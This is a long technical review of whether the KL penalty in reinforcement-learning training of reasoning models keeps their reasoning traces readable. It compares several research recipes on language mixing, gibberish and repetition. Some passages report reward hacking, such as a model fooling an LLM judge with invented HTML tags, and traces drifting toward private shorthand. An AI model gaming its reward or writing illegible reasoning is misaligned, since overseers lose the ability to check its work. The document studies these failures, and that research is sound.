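The second group, led by researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, explained its reasoning more carefully. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the familiar reason for the KL penalty, which is to keep the policy near texts where a learned reward model is accurate. They argue that they can remove the penalty because a rule-based checker compares answers equally well however much the model's writing changes.

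Liu and colleagues also give two practical reasons for removing the penalty. The first is that it saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. By verl's rule of thumb of two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes, and it has to process every sampled trace. The second is that performance may improve, for which they cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, a recipe whose developers tested the penalty. Liu and colleagues did not test it themselves and assume $\beta=0$ throughout the paper. The same value is listed in *OAT Upstream DR.GRPO*, documentation from maxent-grpo, a separate project that reruns their released code.

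Another result in the Dr. GRPO paper gives a better reason for removing the penalty than either group gave. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with only the question as its prompt. It averaged 7.9% with the R1-Zero template, which asks for reasoning and answer in separate tags. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to roughly 40% with either prompt, given a suitable set of questions. Because the reference model receives the same prompt as the policy, a KL penalty in the R1-Zero template runs would have pulled the policy back toward a model whose accuracy the template had sharply reduced. When the starting model writes poorly with the training prompt, there is little reason to keep the policy close to it, for either accuracy or readability.

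### The length bias

The paper's main contribution is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in response length during training to GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, $|o_i|$, which the DAPO team also identified as a problem. This division gives each token a larger update when the response is short. Training therefore favors short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones, since a longer wrong response spreads the penalty over more tokens.

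Dr. GRPO replaces $|o_i|$ with a constant, such as the token limit, so that a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its output. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In a group of eight with 0-or-1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 if four answers are correct and about 0.33 if only one is, so GRPO multiplies the rewards by 2 in the first case and by about 3 in the second.

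To test the correction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. This did not happen with Dr. GRPO, which also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks. $\beta$ was zero in both runs, so the KL term cannot explain the difference.

GRPO's averaging could also explain rambling and repetitive traces. In Interconnects, Lambert describes GRPO runs at his laboratory, and reportedly at others, in which responses grew long and repetitive until they reached the maximum length and benchmark performance fell to zero. He thought the change to the averaging in either DAPO or Dr. GRPO might help. If the cause is that the averaging penalizes long wrong answers too lightly, repetition in a run without a KL penalty need not come from the missing penalty. However, the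 comparison measured only the length of wrong answers, and shorter answers are not necessarily clearer.

### Measurements in the Dr. GRPO study

Liu and colleagues examined their models in more ways than the DAPO team did. They measured some properties closely related to readability, but not readability itself.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training", which introduced Dr. GRPO, evaluates its models mainly on accuracy. Its best model, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight GPUs, scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and averaged 51.4% across five benchmarks. The evaluation limited most models to 3,000 tokens per response, whereas DAPO allowed up to 20,480. Even if every trace from this model were clear, that would be little evidence about the very long samples in which the DAPO team saw gibberish.

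They also asked whether base models answer a question or merely continue the text. They had GPT-4o-mini judge this for responses to 500 problems from the MATH dataset and told it to ignore quality. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, even without a template, so the researchers suspected that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data. A response can pass this test and still be impossible to follow. The researchers also ran the test before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how training changed the writing.

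The study of self-reflection came closest to measuring readability. The researchers looked for passages in which a model checks or reconsiders its work by searching responses for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", then had GPT-4o-mini confirm the matches. They found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced such passages before DeepSeek trained it into R1-Zero. Their instructions to GPT-4o-mini also included a category for responses that were off-topic, nonsensical, incoherent or overly repetitive. They report the responses that contained self-reflection but give no figures for this category. Those figures would have been a crude measure of readability, though they would also have included clear but irrelevant responses.

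The paper also compares responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero to the same MATH questions. Correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Responses that did not follow the required format became more common after training. DeepSeek had left open whether R1-Zero's language mixing came from its base model. Counting the responses in each set that contained both English and Chinese would have done much to answer that question, but the paper includes no such count.

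### Wording that the checker ignores

Both arguments are reasonable for the problems they address. An integer checker has far fewer weaknesses to exploit than a learned reward model, and a penalty strong enough to prevent large changes could well prevent long reasoning. But neither group considered that the penalty also preserves the reference model's preferences among texts that earn equal reward. Liu and colleagues' point that the checker works equally well on unfamiliar writing helps explain the risk. A reward model trained on ordinary prose might at least score strange prose unpredictably, whereas the checker's score doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written.

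Both groups could reply that a model that already writes readable text has no reward-driven reason to stop. There is theoretical support for this. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that when rewards are binary, each step of policy gradient training (the family of methods to which GRPO belongs) aims at the current policy with its wrong answers removed:

$$\pi'(y)=\begin{cases}\pi(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

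where $p$ is the probability that the current policy answers correctly. Every correct text is scaled up by the same factor, so if clear correct traces outnumber cryptic ones by 99 to 1 before the step, they do so afterward. Of all the policies that are always right, this is the closest to the current one in KL divergence. The researchers prove that, under suitable conditions, training as a whole converges to the closest correct policy that the network can represent. In effect, the algorithm already has some of the restraint that the penalty was supposed to provide. The finding that most of DAPO's token probabilities barely changed points the same way.

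The reply is persuasive as a default expectation, but it has gaps. DAPO's reward depends on length as well as correctness. Its Soft Overlong Punishment applies no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then a growing one that reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct trace of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 0.5, while the same argument in 16,384 tokens gets 1. On problems that produce the longest traces, the reward therefore favors terser writing, which might mean cutting needless repetition or cutting words that a reader needs.

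The comparison of token probabilities is also weaker evidence of readability than it first appears. *Sparse but Critical* compares the two models at each position on text that the trained model has already written. If that text has switched into Chinese or begun to repeat a sentence, the base model may well predict more of the same, and the measured divergence will then be close to zero everywhere except at the token where the switch happened. A few changed positions can therefore make a readable trace unreadable.

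The DAPO team's own runs pose a more direct difficulty. Gibberish appeared in their long samples even though nothing in the reward favored it, and the team attributed it to an averaging rule that punished it too weakly. The reply concerns what the reward encourages, but by the team's account this failure came from how the algorithm turned rewards into updates. A KL penalty might have held back the random words, though it would have been less effective against predictable loops. If the naive GRPO baseline did carry a penalty, as its cited source suggests, some of the gibberish may have appeared despite it.

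## Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork-OR1 and visual-spatial reasoning: the penalty switched on and off

Several other groups trained a model both with and without the KL penalty, a comparison the DAPO and Dr. GRPO teams left out. The penalty slowed learning in some cases and made little difference in others, and in one study training broke down without it. The researchers judged these runs mostly by reward, accuracy, length and KL divergence. Their comments on the quality of the text usually concern other experiments.

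### Open-Reasoner-Zero: the penalty in the loss, in the reward, or absent

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with a 0-or-1 reward for the final answer. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm on which GRPO is based. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model after ten times as many training steps.

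For the KL ablation, Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. One run had the penalty as a separate term in the loss, as GRPO does. Another subtracted it from the reward at each token, so that it reached the policy only through the advantages. The third had no penalty. They report that the run without a penalty was the most stable, performed best and had the best growth in response length. Both forms of the penalty slowed training and used extra computation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, cites this result as evidence that the penalty may be unnecessary at large scale. It also lists two recipes, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still improved substantially.

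Hu and colleagues do not give the coefficient for either penalized run, so a weaker penalty might have done as well as none. The runs were also short, with plots covering 200 steps and average response lengths of up to about 1,200 tokens, whereas responses in the main runs grew to several thousand. The DAPO team saw gibberish in excessively long samples, so the three runs may have ended too early to show any.

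### Repetition under GRPO and PPO

The paper discusses text quality when comparing PPO with GRPO. Hu and colleagues write that GRPO training often deteriorates partway through, with models producing repetitive or incoherent text. In their 7B setup, GRPO broke down at around step 240. Its reward became unstable, nearly all responses reached the length limit, and the average repetition score rose to 1. PPO's score stayed low for all 400 steps shown. *Stop Summation* (2025) borrows code from Open-Reasoner-Zero for its own repetition score. It explains that the calculation compares the text after each position in a response with the text after every other position and measures how long the two match.

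This measures one kind of readability failure, but not the effect of the KL penalty. The Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe has no penalty, and the paper does not mention adding one for the GRPO run. If neither run used one, the PPO result shows that a model can avoid this kind of repetition for several hundred steps without a penalty.

Hu and colleagues credit the critic. With their settings, the advantage of a token is

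$$\hat A_t = R - V(s_t),$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction just before the model writes that token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.8 while the reasoning is going well and 0.1 once the model has begun to loop, and the response then fails. Before normalization, the token that starts the loop has an advantage of −0.8, and tokens well inside the loop have −0.1. Training therefore discourages the step into the loop most strongly, whereas GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. For most of the 7B run, PPO gave repetitive tokens a lower average advantage than GRPO would have. But if a looping response did earn the reward, the tokens inside the loop would have an advantage of 0.9. The critic helps only as long as loops usually lead to failure.

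The paper shows one such loop. The model works through a card problem in clear English and reaches the correct value, 1352/51. It then repeats that fraction until the output ends, without giving a final answer. Hu and colleagues use the example to illustrate the critic's predictions and do not connect it with any KL setting.

Open-Reasoner-Zero also tracks five words as signs of reflection: "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" and "however". Throughout training, correct responses that contained at least one of these words were longer than the average response. The words show that the model reconsidered its work, but "wait" can introduce a clear correction or a muddled one. Another ablation found that training on English problems alone was more stable and accurate than training on a mixture of English and Chinese. The paper reports only reward and length for that experiment, not how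 many traces mixed the two languages.

### Skywork-OR1: a reference that already reasons

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs and that already wrote long traces. The penalty tied the policy to this starting model, so it might have helped to preserve the model's established way of writing traces. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the starting model was a base model with no training in long reasoning.

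He and colleagues trained in stages, raising the length limit between them. They ran the first stage with $\beta=0.001$ and the distilled model as the reference. From the resulting checkpoint, they ran the second stage twice, with $\beta=0.001$ and with $\beta=0$. Both runs allowed 16,000 tokens, sampled 16 responses per question, and had an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell to 0.2. With the penalty, the KL divergence quickly fell toward zero and the AIME 2024 score stopped improving significantly. They therefore set $\beta$ to zero in every stage of their released models. For this ablation, they report only KL divergence and AIME 2024 accuracy.

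A coefficient of 0.001 had a strong effect here, even though R1-Zero was trained with the same value. DeepSeek, however, replaced the reference every 400 steps, while Skywork's policy was still tied to the original distilled model in the second stage. The change in length limit may also have mattered. At the optimum, a small penalty reverses changes that earn much less reward than $\beta$ and leaves those that earn much more, as calculated earlier. The first stage of the ablation may have taught the model to be brief, as happened in a separate Skywork run, where a first stage with an 8,000-token limit cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy on AIME 2024. If so, raising the limit would have removed much of the reward for brevity, and even a weak penalty could then have drawn the model back to its longer style.

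That shortening occurred in Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of the models trained without a KL penalty. It matters for readability because, like DAPO's penalty for long outputs, it could have removed either padding or words that a reader needs, and the accuracy scores cannot show which.

He et al. come closest to discussing text quality in a remark about entropy. They speculate that their entropy bonus, which applies to the whole vocabulary, may raise the probability of many unintended tokens. In runs with a fixed bonus coefficient of 0.0005 or more, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. None of those runs had a KL penalty, and they did not test whether one would have helped. In principle, the penalty would have opposed the drift toward random tokens, so a recipe that removes it and adds an entropy bonus has less protection against that drift.

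### Visual-spatial reasoning: collapse as a falling format reward

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, concluded that the penalty was necessary because training could easily collapse without it. They trained two Qwen2-VL models, which accept images and video, to answer questions such as how many objects of one kind a room contains or how far apart two objects are. A penalty with $\beta = 0.0001$ prevented the collapse.

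Their evidence for the collapse is a chart of the format reward at the two values of $\beta$. This reward is 1 if the response puts the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, as requested, and 0 if it does not. The chart therefore shows that the reward fell, but not whether the text broke down too. A model that had begun to write gibberish would probably omit the tags and score 0, but a model that wrote a clear explanation without the tags would also score 0. The paper includes no sample from the collapsed run.

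It is surprising that such a small penalty helped, since its coefficient is a tenth of R1-Zero's. It may have helped because it still has an effect when the reward gives no guidance. If all 14 responses to a question lose their tags and earn nothing, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the reward cannot move the model back toward the format. The penalty still favors the reference model's behavior, which may include following the instruction to use tags. Liao and colleagues suggest that the result may be specific to visual-spatial problems. It could also be partly due to chance, since there is only one curve per setting. NVIDIA compared the same two values of $\beta$ in its own training, but looked at their effect on entropy.

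A response can follow the format perfectly and still contain an unreadable trace, or none. Liao and colleagues found that the model sometimes satisfied the format while leaving the reasoning section empty and going straight to the answer. When they added a reward for length, some responses just contained extra empty tags. Their default setting was $\beta=0.0001$, so the KL penalty was probably on when this happened. Their best 2-billion-parameter model was trained to give short answers with no reasoning. It scored 35.4% on their main benchmark, against 29.6% and 31.2% for versions trained and tested with written reasoning or observations.

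### Different strengths and mixed effects on length

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, varied the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, accuracy was highest when $\beta$ was 0.0075 or 0.01. Smaller values brought no improvement, and the *DeepSeekMath* value of 0.04 made accuracy significantly worse. Lian also tracked KL divergence, response length and the size of the updates.

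The paper warns that a policy trained without the penalty may drift until its output is incoherent or irrelevant. Lian raises this risk when describing DAPO but gives no samples or measurements of incoherent text. In the experiments, GRPO's responses became shorter at small values of $\beta$ and sometimes contained no reasoning. Lian attributes this to GRPO's bias toward short correct answers, and found that a larger format reward could counter it. These responses gave readers less reasoning to examine, even if the remaining text was clear.

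In Open-Reasoner-Zero, by contrast, responses grew more without the penalty. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports a similar tendency in models trained to translate. With $\beta=0$, responses first shortened and then gradually lengthened. Translation quality had already improved significantly before the main increase in length, so the extra text was not the main source of the improvement.

*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty had opposite effects with two different rewards. With ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, removing it raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0% and average length from 763 to 779 tokens. With the paper's proposed reward, removing it lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3% and length from 602 to 560 tokens. Differences this small could easily be noise.

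The penalty does not reliably prevent collapse either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, without checking their answers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ only moderately reduced the collapse. This result is less relevant to the recipes here, because a model can earn that reward by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate.

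### Experiments prompted by nonsense or concerned with wording

*Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. During training, the model produced nonsensical and repetitive outputs, and its developers suspected that instability was the cause. They tried a KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$, but the reward stopped rising. They then tried other ways to stabilize training and found that strict limits on the size of each update were effective.

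This ablation addresses readability more directly than the others, because the developers hoped the penalty would remove nonsense that had appeared without it. But they compare the two runs only by reward, and the reward curve could have looked the same if the penalty had eliminated the nonsense while slowing learning. They had a good reason to reject the penalty for their purposes, but their result doesn't show whether it made the text more coherent.

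*MiroMind-M1* (2025), which presents a mathematical reasoning model, notes that leaving out the KL term can let a model drift far from its starting point and behave poorly. Its developers chose a more specific remedy, a penalty for repetition that is larger the earlier the repetition begins. They found that this made training more stable, judging by AIME scores. Their comparison varied the repetition penalty, not the KL term, so it did not test whether leaving out the KL term causes drift.

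*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) measured wording with and without the KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 500 steps with a per-token length penalty at four strengths, including zero, and with the KL coefficient $\beta$ set to 0 or 0.04. The prompts concerned grammatical alternations, where English allows two wordings for the same meaning. The researchers also tested four alternations further removed from the training task. Of these, only the genitive, the choice between phrases like "the roof of the house" and "the house's roof", shifted as the length penalty rose, and only without the KL penalty.

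Both phrases are easy to read, and the experiment did not involve reasoning traces, but the result fits the earlier calculation. Without a KL penalty, a reward for brevity changed the model's wording, and a penalty of 0.04 was enough to prevent that change. The shortening in Skywork-OR1 came from a similar pressure on length, also without a KL penalty, but nobody measured its effect on the wording.

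### Why accuracy, length and KL divergence cannot stand in for readability

A model can give correct answers in barely readable text. *Stop Summation* trained Qwen2.5-7B with a checker and a learned model that scored individual steps. After about 360 updates, responses that the checker marked as correct became long and highly repetitive, and the model learned the pattern within five updates. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to readability, as may have happened with the released DAPO model. When Hu and colleagues tested it on GPQA Diamond, it scored 16.0%, against 55.5% for their own model. It tended to answer with an integer even when none of the options was one, and they suspected the cause was DAPO's conversion of every training answer to an integer.

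Response length is just as ambiguous. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, responses grew during successful PPO training, but they also hit the length limit when GRPO training collapsed into repetition. Shorter responses may contain less padding, as may be the case in Skywork-OR1, or no reasoning at all, as in some of Lian's runs.

KL divergence doesn't directly measure readability. A policy with a divergence of exactly zero writes just as the reference does, but above zero the divergence depends on how improbable a change was under the reference, whether or not the change makes the text harder to read. The table gives invented examples, with the divergence calculated over whole traces using natural logarithms.

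| Change from the reference model | KL divergence per trace | Effect on readability |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes a clear, correct solution that the reference writes once in 1,000 attempts | 6.9 | Stays clear |
| Writes a 20-token burst of nonsense in one trace out of 100 | 2.0 | Occasional gibberish |
| Always writes plainly, where the reference does so half the time and is otherwise cryptic | 0.69 | Better |
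| Always writes cryptically, where the reference does so half the time and is otherwise plain | 0.69 | Worse |
| Switches languages in 10% of traces, up from 0.1% | 0.37 | More language mixing |

If a policy keeps only a share $q$ of the reference's texts, in their original proportions, the divergence is $-\log q$. This gives 6.9 for one text in 1,000 and 0.69 for half of them. For the burst of nonsense, suppose the policy makes each of the 20 tokens about 22,000 times as probable as the reference does. Each then contributes about 10, for a total of 200 in the affected trace and an average of 2 over 100 traces. The figure for language switching is

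$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.001}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999}\approx 0.37,$$

assuming that the policy continues as the reference would once it has switched.

In the table, a hundredfold increase in language mixing produces the smallest divergence, 0.37, and better reasoning in plain English produces the largest. Training curves often show the average divergence per token, which makes the increase in language mixing even harder to see. In traces of 5,000 tokens, 0.37 becomes about 0.00007.

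*ARMOR* also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over texts drawn from the reference, to check whether the policy can still produce the range of texts that the reference did. This measure is infinite in both of the table's examples of plain and cryptic writing, because in each the policy has completely abandoned one of the styles. It shows that a style has disappeared, but not whether the loss makes the text harder to read.

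In Skywork-OR1, the penalized run's divergence fell close to zero, so its traces probably resembled those of the distilled model. The run without a penalty ended further from that model, and its traces could have been clearer, more cryptic or about the same. Grading traces from both second-stage checkpoints on the same problems would have shown which.

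## NVIDIA's prolonged training: a small penalty with a moving reference

NVIDIA and Skywork both started from models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Skywork dropped the KL penalty after a coefficient of 0.001 stalled training. But in *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept a penalty a tenth as strong and periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They wanted to train a small model for far longer than usual without its progress stalling.

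### Eight runs from a distilled model

The NVIDIA team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Programs scored the answers, giving 0 or 1 in mathematics and science and partial credit in the other domains. None of the rewards depended on the wording of the trace. Even when an instruction-following prompt specified a format, such as three paragraphs, the team scored only the text after the trace.

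Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. The settings changed between its eight successive runs. The algorithm was GRPO with several of DAPO's changes, including a looser upper clipping limit (0.4, compared with DAPO's 0.28). The KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, was 0.0001, so making a token ten times as probable as under the reference adds a penalty of only 0.00014.

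The NVIDIA team generated training samples at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. If one word is 99 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is about 46 times as likely at 1.2 and about 2,100 times as likely at 0.6, the temperature the team used for evaluation. So the training samples probably contained more odd wording than a user of the finished model would see, and training reinforced that wording whenever the answer was right. DeepSeek had lowered the temperature in R1's second stage because higher values produced incoherent text. The NVIDIA team found that training at 0.6 was unstable early on, but it compared temperatures by reward and validation accuracy, not by reading the samples.

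Like Lambert, the team argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models. Its own starting checkpoint already produced coherent traces. Keeping the penalty might therefore help readability by preserving that coherence, but the team names only stable training and sustained entropy as benefits.

### Entropy with and without the penalty

*Scaling Up RL* compares four settings: GRPO with $\beta=0$, GRPO with $\beta=0.0001$, DAPO's looser clipping, and an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy near a target. With $\beta=0$ and no other remedy, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. The other three settings each reduced the collapse to some degree. The team considered the entropy bonus too sensitive to the choice of target and combined the KL penalty with the looser clipping.

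None of the four settings combined the penalty with the clipping, so the comparison does not show how much the penalty adds to the clipping. It may add less than it did on its own, because the final recipe discarded questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and on those questions only the penalty would have changed the model.

The team concludes that its methods balance exploration with "coherent, high-quality generations". It did not grade any traces for readability or include any in the paper, so its evidence for that description is a set of training curves. Higher entropy could come from a wider range of sensible approaches or just from more random words.

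*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a test that could have checked the claim. The researchers cut off a trace before its answer, hide the problem, and ask another model to predict where the reasoning is heading. They also have models read their own traces. If a model could predict the answer from its own traces but other models could not, that would suggest private shorthand. The test would be easy to run on checkpoints trained with $\beta=0$ and $\beta=0.0001$.

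A KL penalty did restrain strange text in another experiment. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with another language model judging the answers. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this. But its coefficient was 0.05, 500 times NVIDIA's, and the judge read the reasoning, so odd text could earn reward directly, which it can't do with an answer checker.

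### Repetition in Run 3

The NVIDIA team saw one failure in the model's text. In Run 3, after the team added instruction-following problems, response length jumped, mainly because the model repeated its answers and did not produce an end token. The KL penalty was on at the time. In Runs 4 and 5, the team penalized responses that did not end properly, and responses became modestly shorter.

A penalty of this size had little chance of preventing the repetition. Since the reference model would probably also continue a loop already under way, the penalty would have to act where the loop begins. Suppose that the reference would end the response at that point with probability 0.99 and the policy does so with probability 0.5. The divergence at that token is

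$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.6,$$

and multiplying by $\beta$ gives a cost of 0.00016.

The rewards may also have allowed the repetition to increase. A checker that only extracts the answer could still have given full marks to a response that repeated the right answer up to the length limit. The team does not explain the cause, but it needed a separate penalty, which suggests that the existing rewards did not discourage the repetition enough. The repetition seems to have affected the answers more than the reasoning, so the traces may have been readable until it began.

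The team noticed the problem because it was tracking response length, which language mixing or private shorthand might not have changed. The team does not report how many responses were repetitive before or after the fix.

### How a reference reset works

Training begins with the distilled model as the reference. As the policy moves away from it, the KL term grows. According to the team, this term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy changes less and less. When validation scores fall or level off, the team replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. The policy and reference are then nearly identical, so the penalty drops to almost nothing. The team also clears the optimizer's state, which holds running averages of past gradients, and resumes training, sometimes with new data or a different reward.

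After a reset, the KL curve shows only how far the policy has moved since that reset. A low value late in training therefore does not mean the model still writes like the original model.

When Run 1 was extended, the model's scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. Run 2 began with the first reset and used the same settings, and its validation scores kept improving. The reset changed both the reference and the optimizer state, so this comparison does not show which change helped. A long series of interventions is not always necessary. *JustRL* (2025) describes a single-stage run from the same starting model that improved steadily for more than 4,000 steps with fixed settings. The resulting model averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.08% for ProRL v2, NVIDIA's later model, and used half as much compute.

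### Why the original style loses its hold

As with R1-Zero, each reset lets small differences in reward build up further. A stage that reaches its optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, and the result becomes the next reference. If $\pi_0$ is the distilled model and $r(y)$ the reward for text $y$, then after $n$ stages, and therefore $n-1$ resets,

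$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_{n-1}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\propto$ means equal apart from the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A single run against the original model with a coefficient of $\beta/n$ has the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result. The NVIDIA team describes one reset before Run 2 and two more during Runs 6 and 7, which makes at least four stages. If every run began with a reset, there were eight. The effective coefficient at the end would then be between 0.000025 and 0.0000125.

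Suppose the distilled model writes 999 traces entirely in English for every one that mixes languages, and a mixed trace earns 0.0001 more reward, perhaps from a small bonus for brevity. With $\beta=0.0001$, each completed stage multiplies the odds of an English trace by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The last column of the table shows the odds if training falls short of the optimum and the effective coefficient is three times the ideal one.

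| Stages | Every stage converges | Effective coefficient three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 to 1 for English | 716 to 1 for English |
| 2 | 135 to 1 for English | 513 to 1 for English |
| 4 | 18 to 1 for English | 263 to 1 for English |
| 8 | 3 to 1 for mixed | 69 to 1 for English |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equally rewarded texts keep the relative odds they had under the original model, however low the KL coefficient. In theory, resets therefore weaken the original model's influence only on wording that affects the reward. In practice, the odds of equally rewarded wordings may also drift by chance during training, and a reset would make the drifted odds part of the new reference.

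The calculation also assumes the same reward throughout, whereas the NVIDIA team changed the conditions between runs. With rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ in successive stages, the optimum becomes

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)+\dots+r_n(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With a fixed reference, only the last reward would appear in the formula. Resets therefore preserve changes that an earlier stage rewarded, even after the reason for them is gone. In Run 1, for example, the model adapted to an 8,000-token limit by writing shorter responses. If this encouraged a terse style, later references would have preserved it when Run 8 raised the limit to 16,000. Skywork's fixed reference, by contrast, may have drawn the model back to its longer style.

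The choice of reference snapshot also matters. If the reference had been copied during the repetition in Run 3, the penalty would have preserved that repetition too.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how far training falls short of the ideal by training Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds, replacing the reference between rounds. In both tasks, the model chose the next step from a short list. Each choice had a known reward, so they could calculate the ideal probabilities and compare them with the model's. The effective coefficient still fell from round to round, but it was 3.04 times the ideal value in one task and 3.45 times in the other. The gap was close to zero at high coefficients and grew at lower ones, which they attribute to too few training steps and samples. Their main runs used a coefficient of 0.375,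 so NVIDIA's stages may have ended much further from their optimum than assumed in the last column of the table.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that under GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, the optimum of each update depends on how often the previous policy succeeded. The factor therefore varies from stage to stage, unlike in the example.

GRPO's penalty also differs slightly from the one in the formula. The NVIDIA team calls its estimate of the KL divergence unbiased, which is true of the estimate's value. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that when the estimate is part of the loss, its gradient, which determines how the model changes, is biased. Before multiplication by $\beta$, the gradient pushes with a strength of 0.9 against a token that has become ten times as probable as under the reference, and 0.999 against one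 that has become a thousand times as probable. With the true divergence, the strengths would be 2.3 and 6.9. GRPO's penalty therefore pushes only slightly harder against an extremely improbable word, of the kind that turns up in gibberish, than against a slightly unusual one.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* supports its warning about very small coefficients with a toy experiment in which the policy chooses each token based only on the previous one. For all eight random base models, training made nearly every output valid, but entropy collapsed toward zero. The formula instead predicts the base model with its invalid outputs removed. If larger networks behave similarly, resets could narrow the model's writing to a few styles, which could be clear or cryptic.

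Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference with weakening the penalty. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, once with $\beta=0.3$ and a reset every 200 steps, and once with $\beta=0.06$ and no resets. By the formula, the two should match after five stages. At about that point, the reward model used in training scored them similarly, but a separate, more reliable reward model scored the run with resets significantly higher. Lowering $\beta$ stage by stage against a fixed reference did not match the resets either. They suggest that long stages lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. This advantage may not carry over to an exact answer checker, and they measured summary quality, not the readability of reasoning.

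### The follow-up, ProRL v2

In *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA extended training from 2,000 steps to 3,000. It reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence spiked or validation scores stalled, and no longer cleared the optimizer state. It also added an intermittent length penalty, which was on for, for example, 100 updates out of every 600. While the penalty is on, terse wording can earn extra reward, and a reset during or soon after that period could make the terseness part of the new reference.

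NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that, even with resets, the model's progress stalled or began to reverse after thousands of steps. *ProRL Agent* (2026) nevertheless keeps a small penalty, using $\beta=0.0001$ with DAPO to train models on software engineering tasks.

NVIDIA examined the wording of ProRL v2's outputs in one respect, finding that they shared fewer short word sequences with pretraining data than before. The company takes this as a sign of innovation. New ideas could reduce this overlap, but so could private shorthand or garbled phrases, since both are rare in human writing.

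*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a paper from outside NVIDIA, also examined traces from ProRL v2. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to compare ProRL v2's derivations with those of its starting model on up to twelve problems that only ProRL v2 had solved. The comparison was not blinded to which model wrote each derivation or whether it was correct. Because the sample includes only ProRL v2's successes, it would miss any loop that never reached an answer.

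## Magistral: no penalty, mixed languages, and a reward for one language

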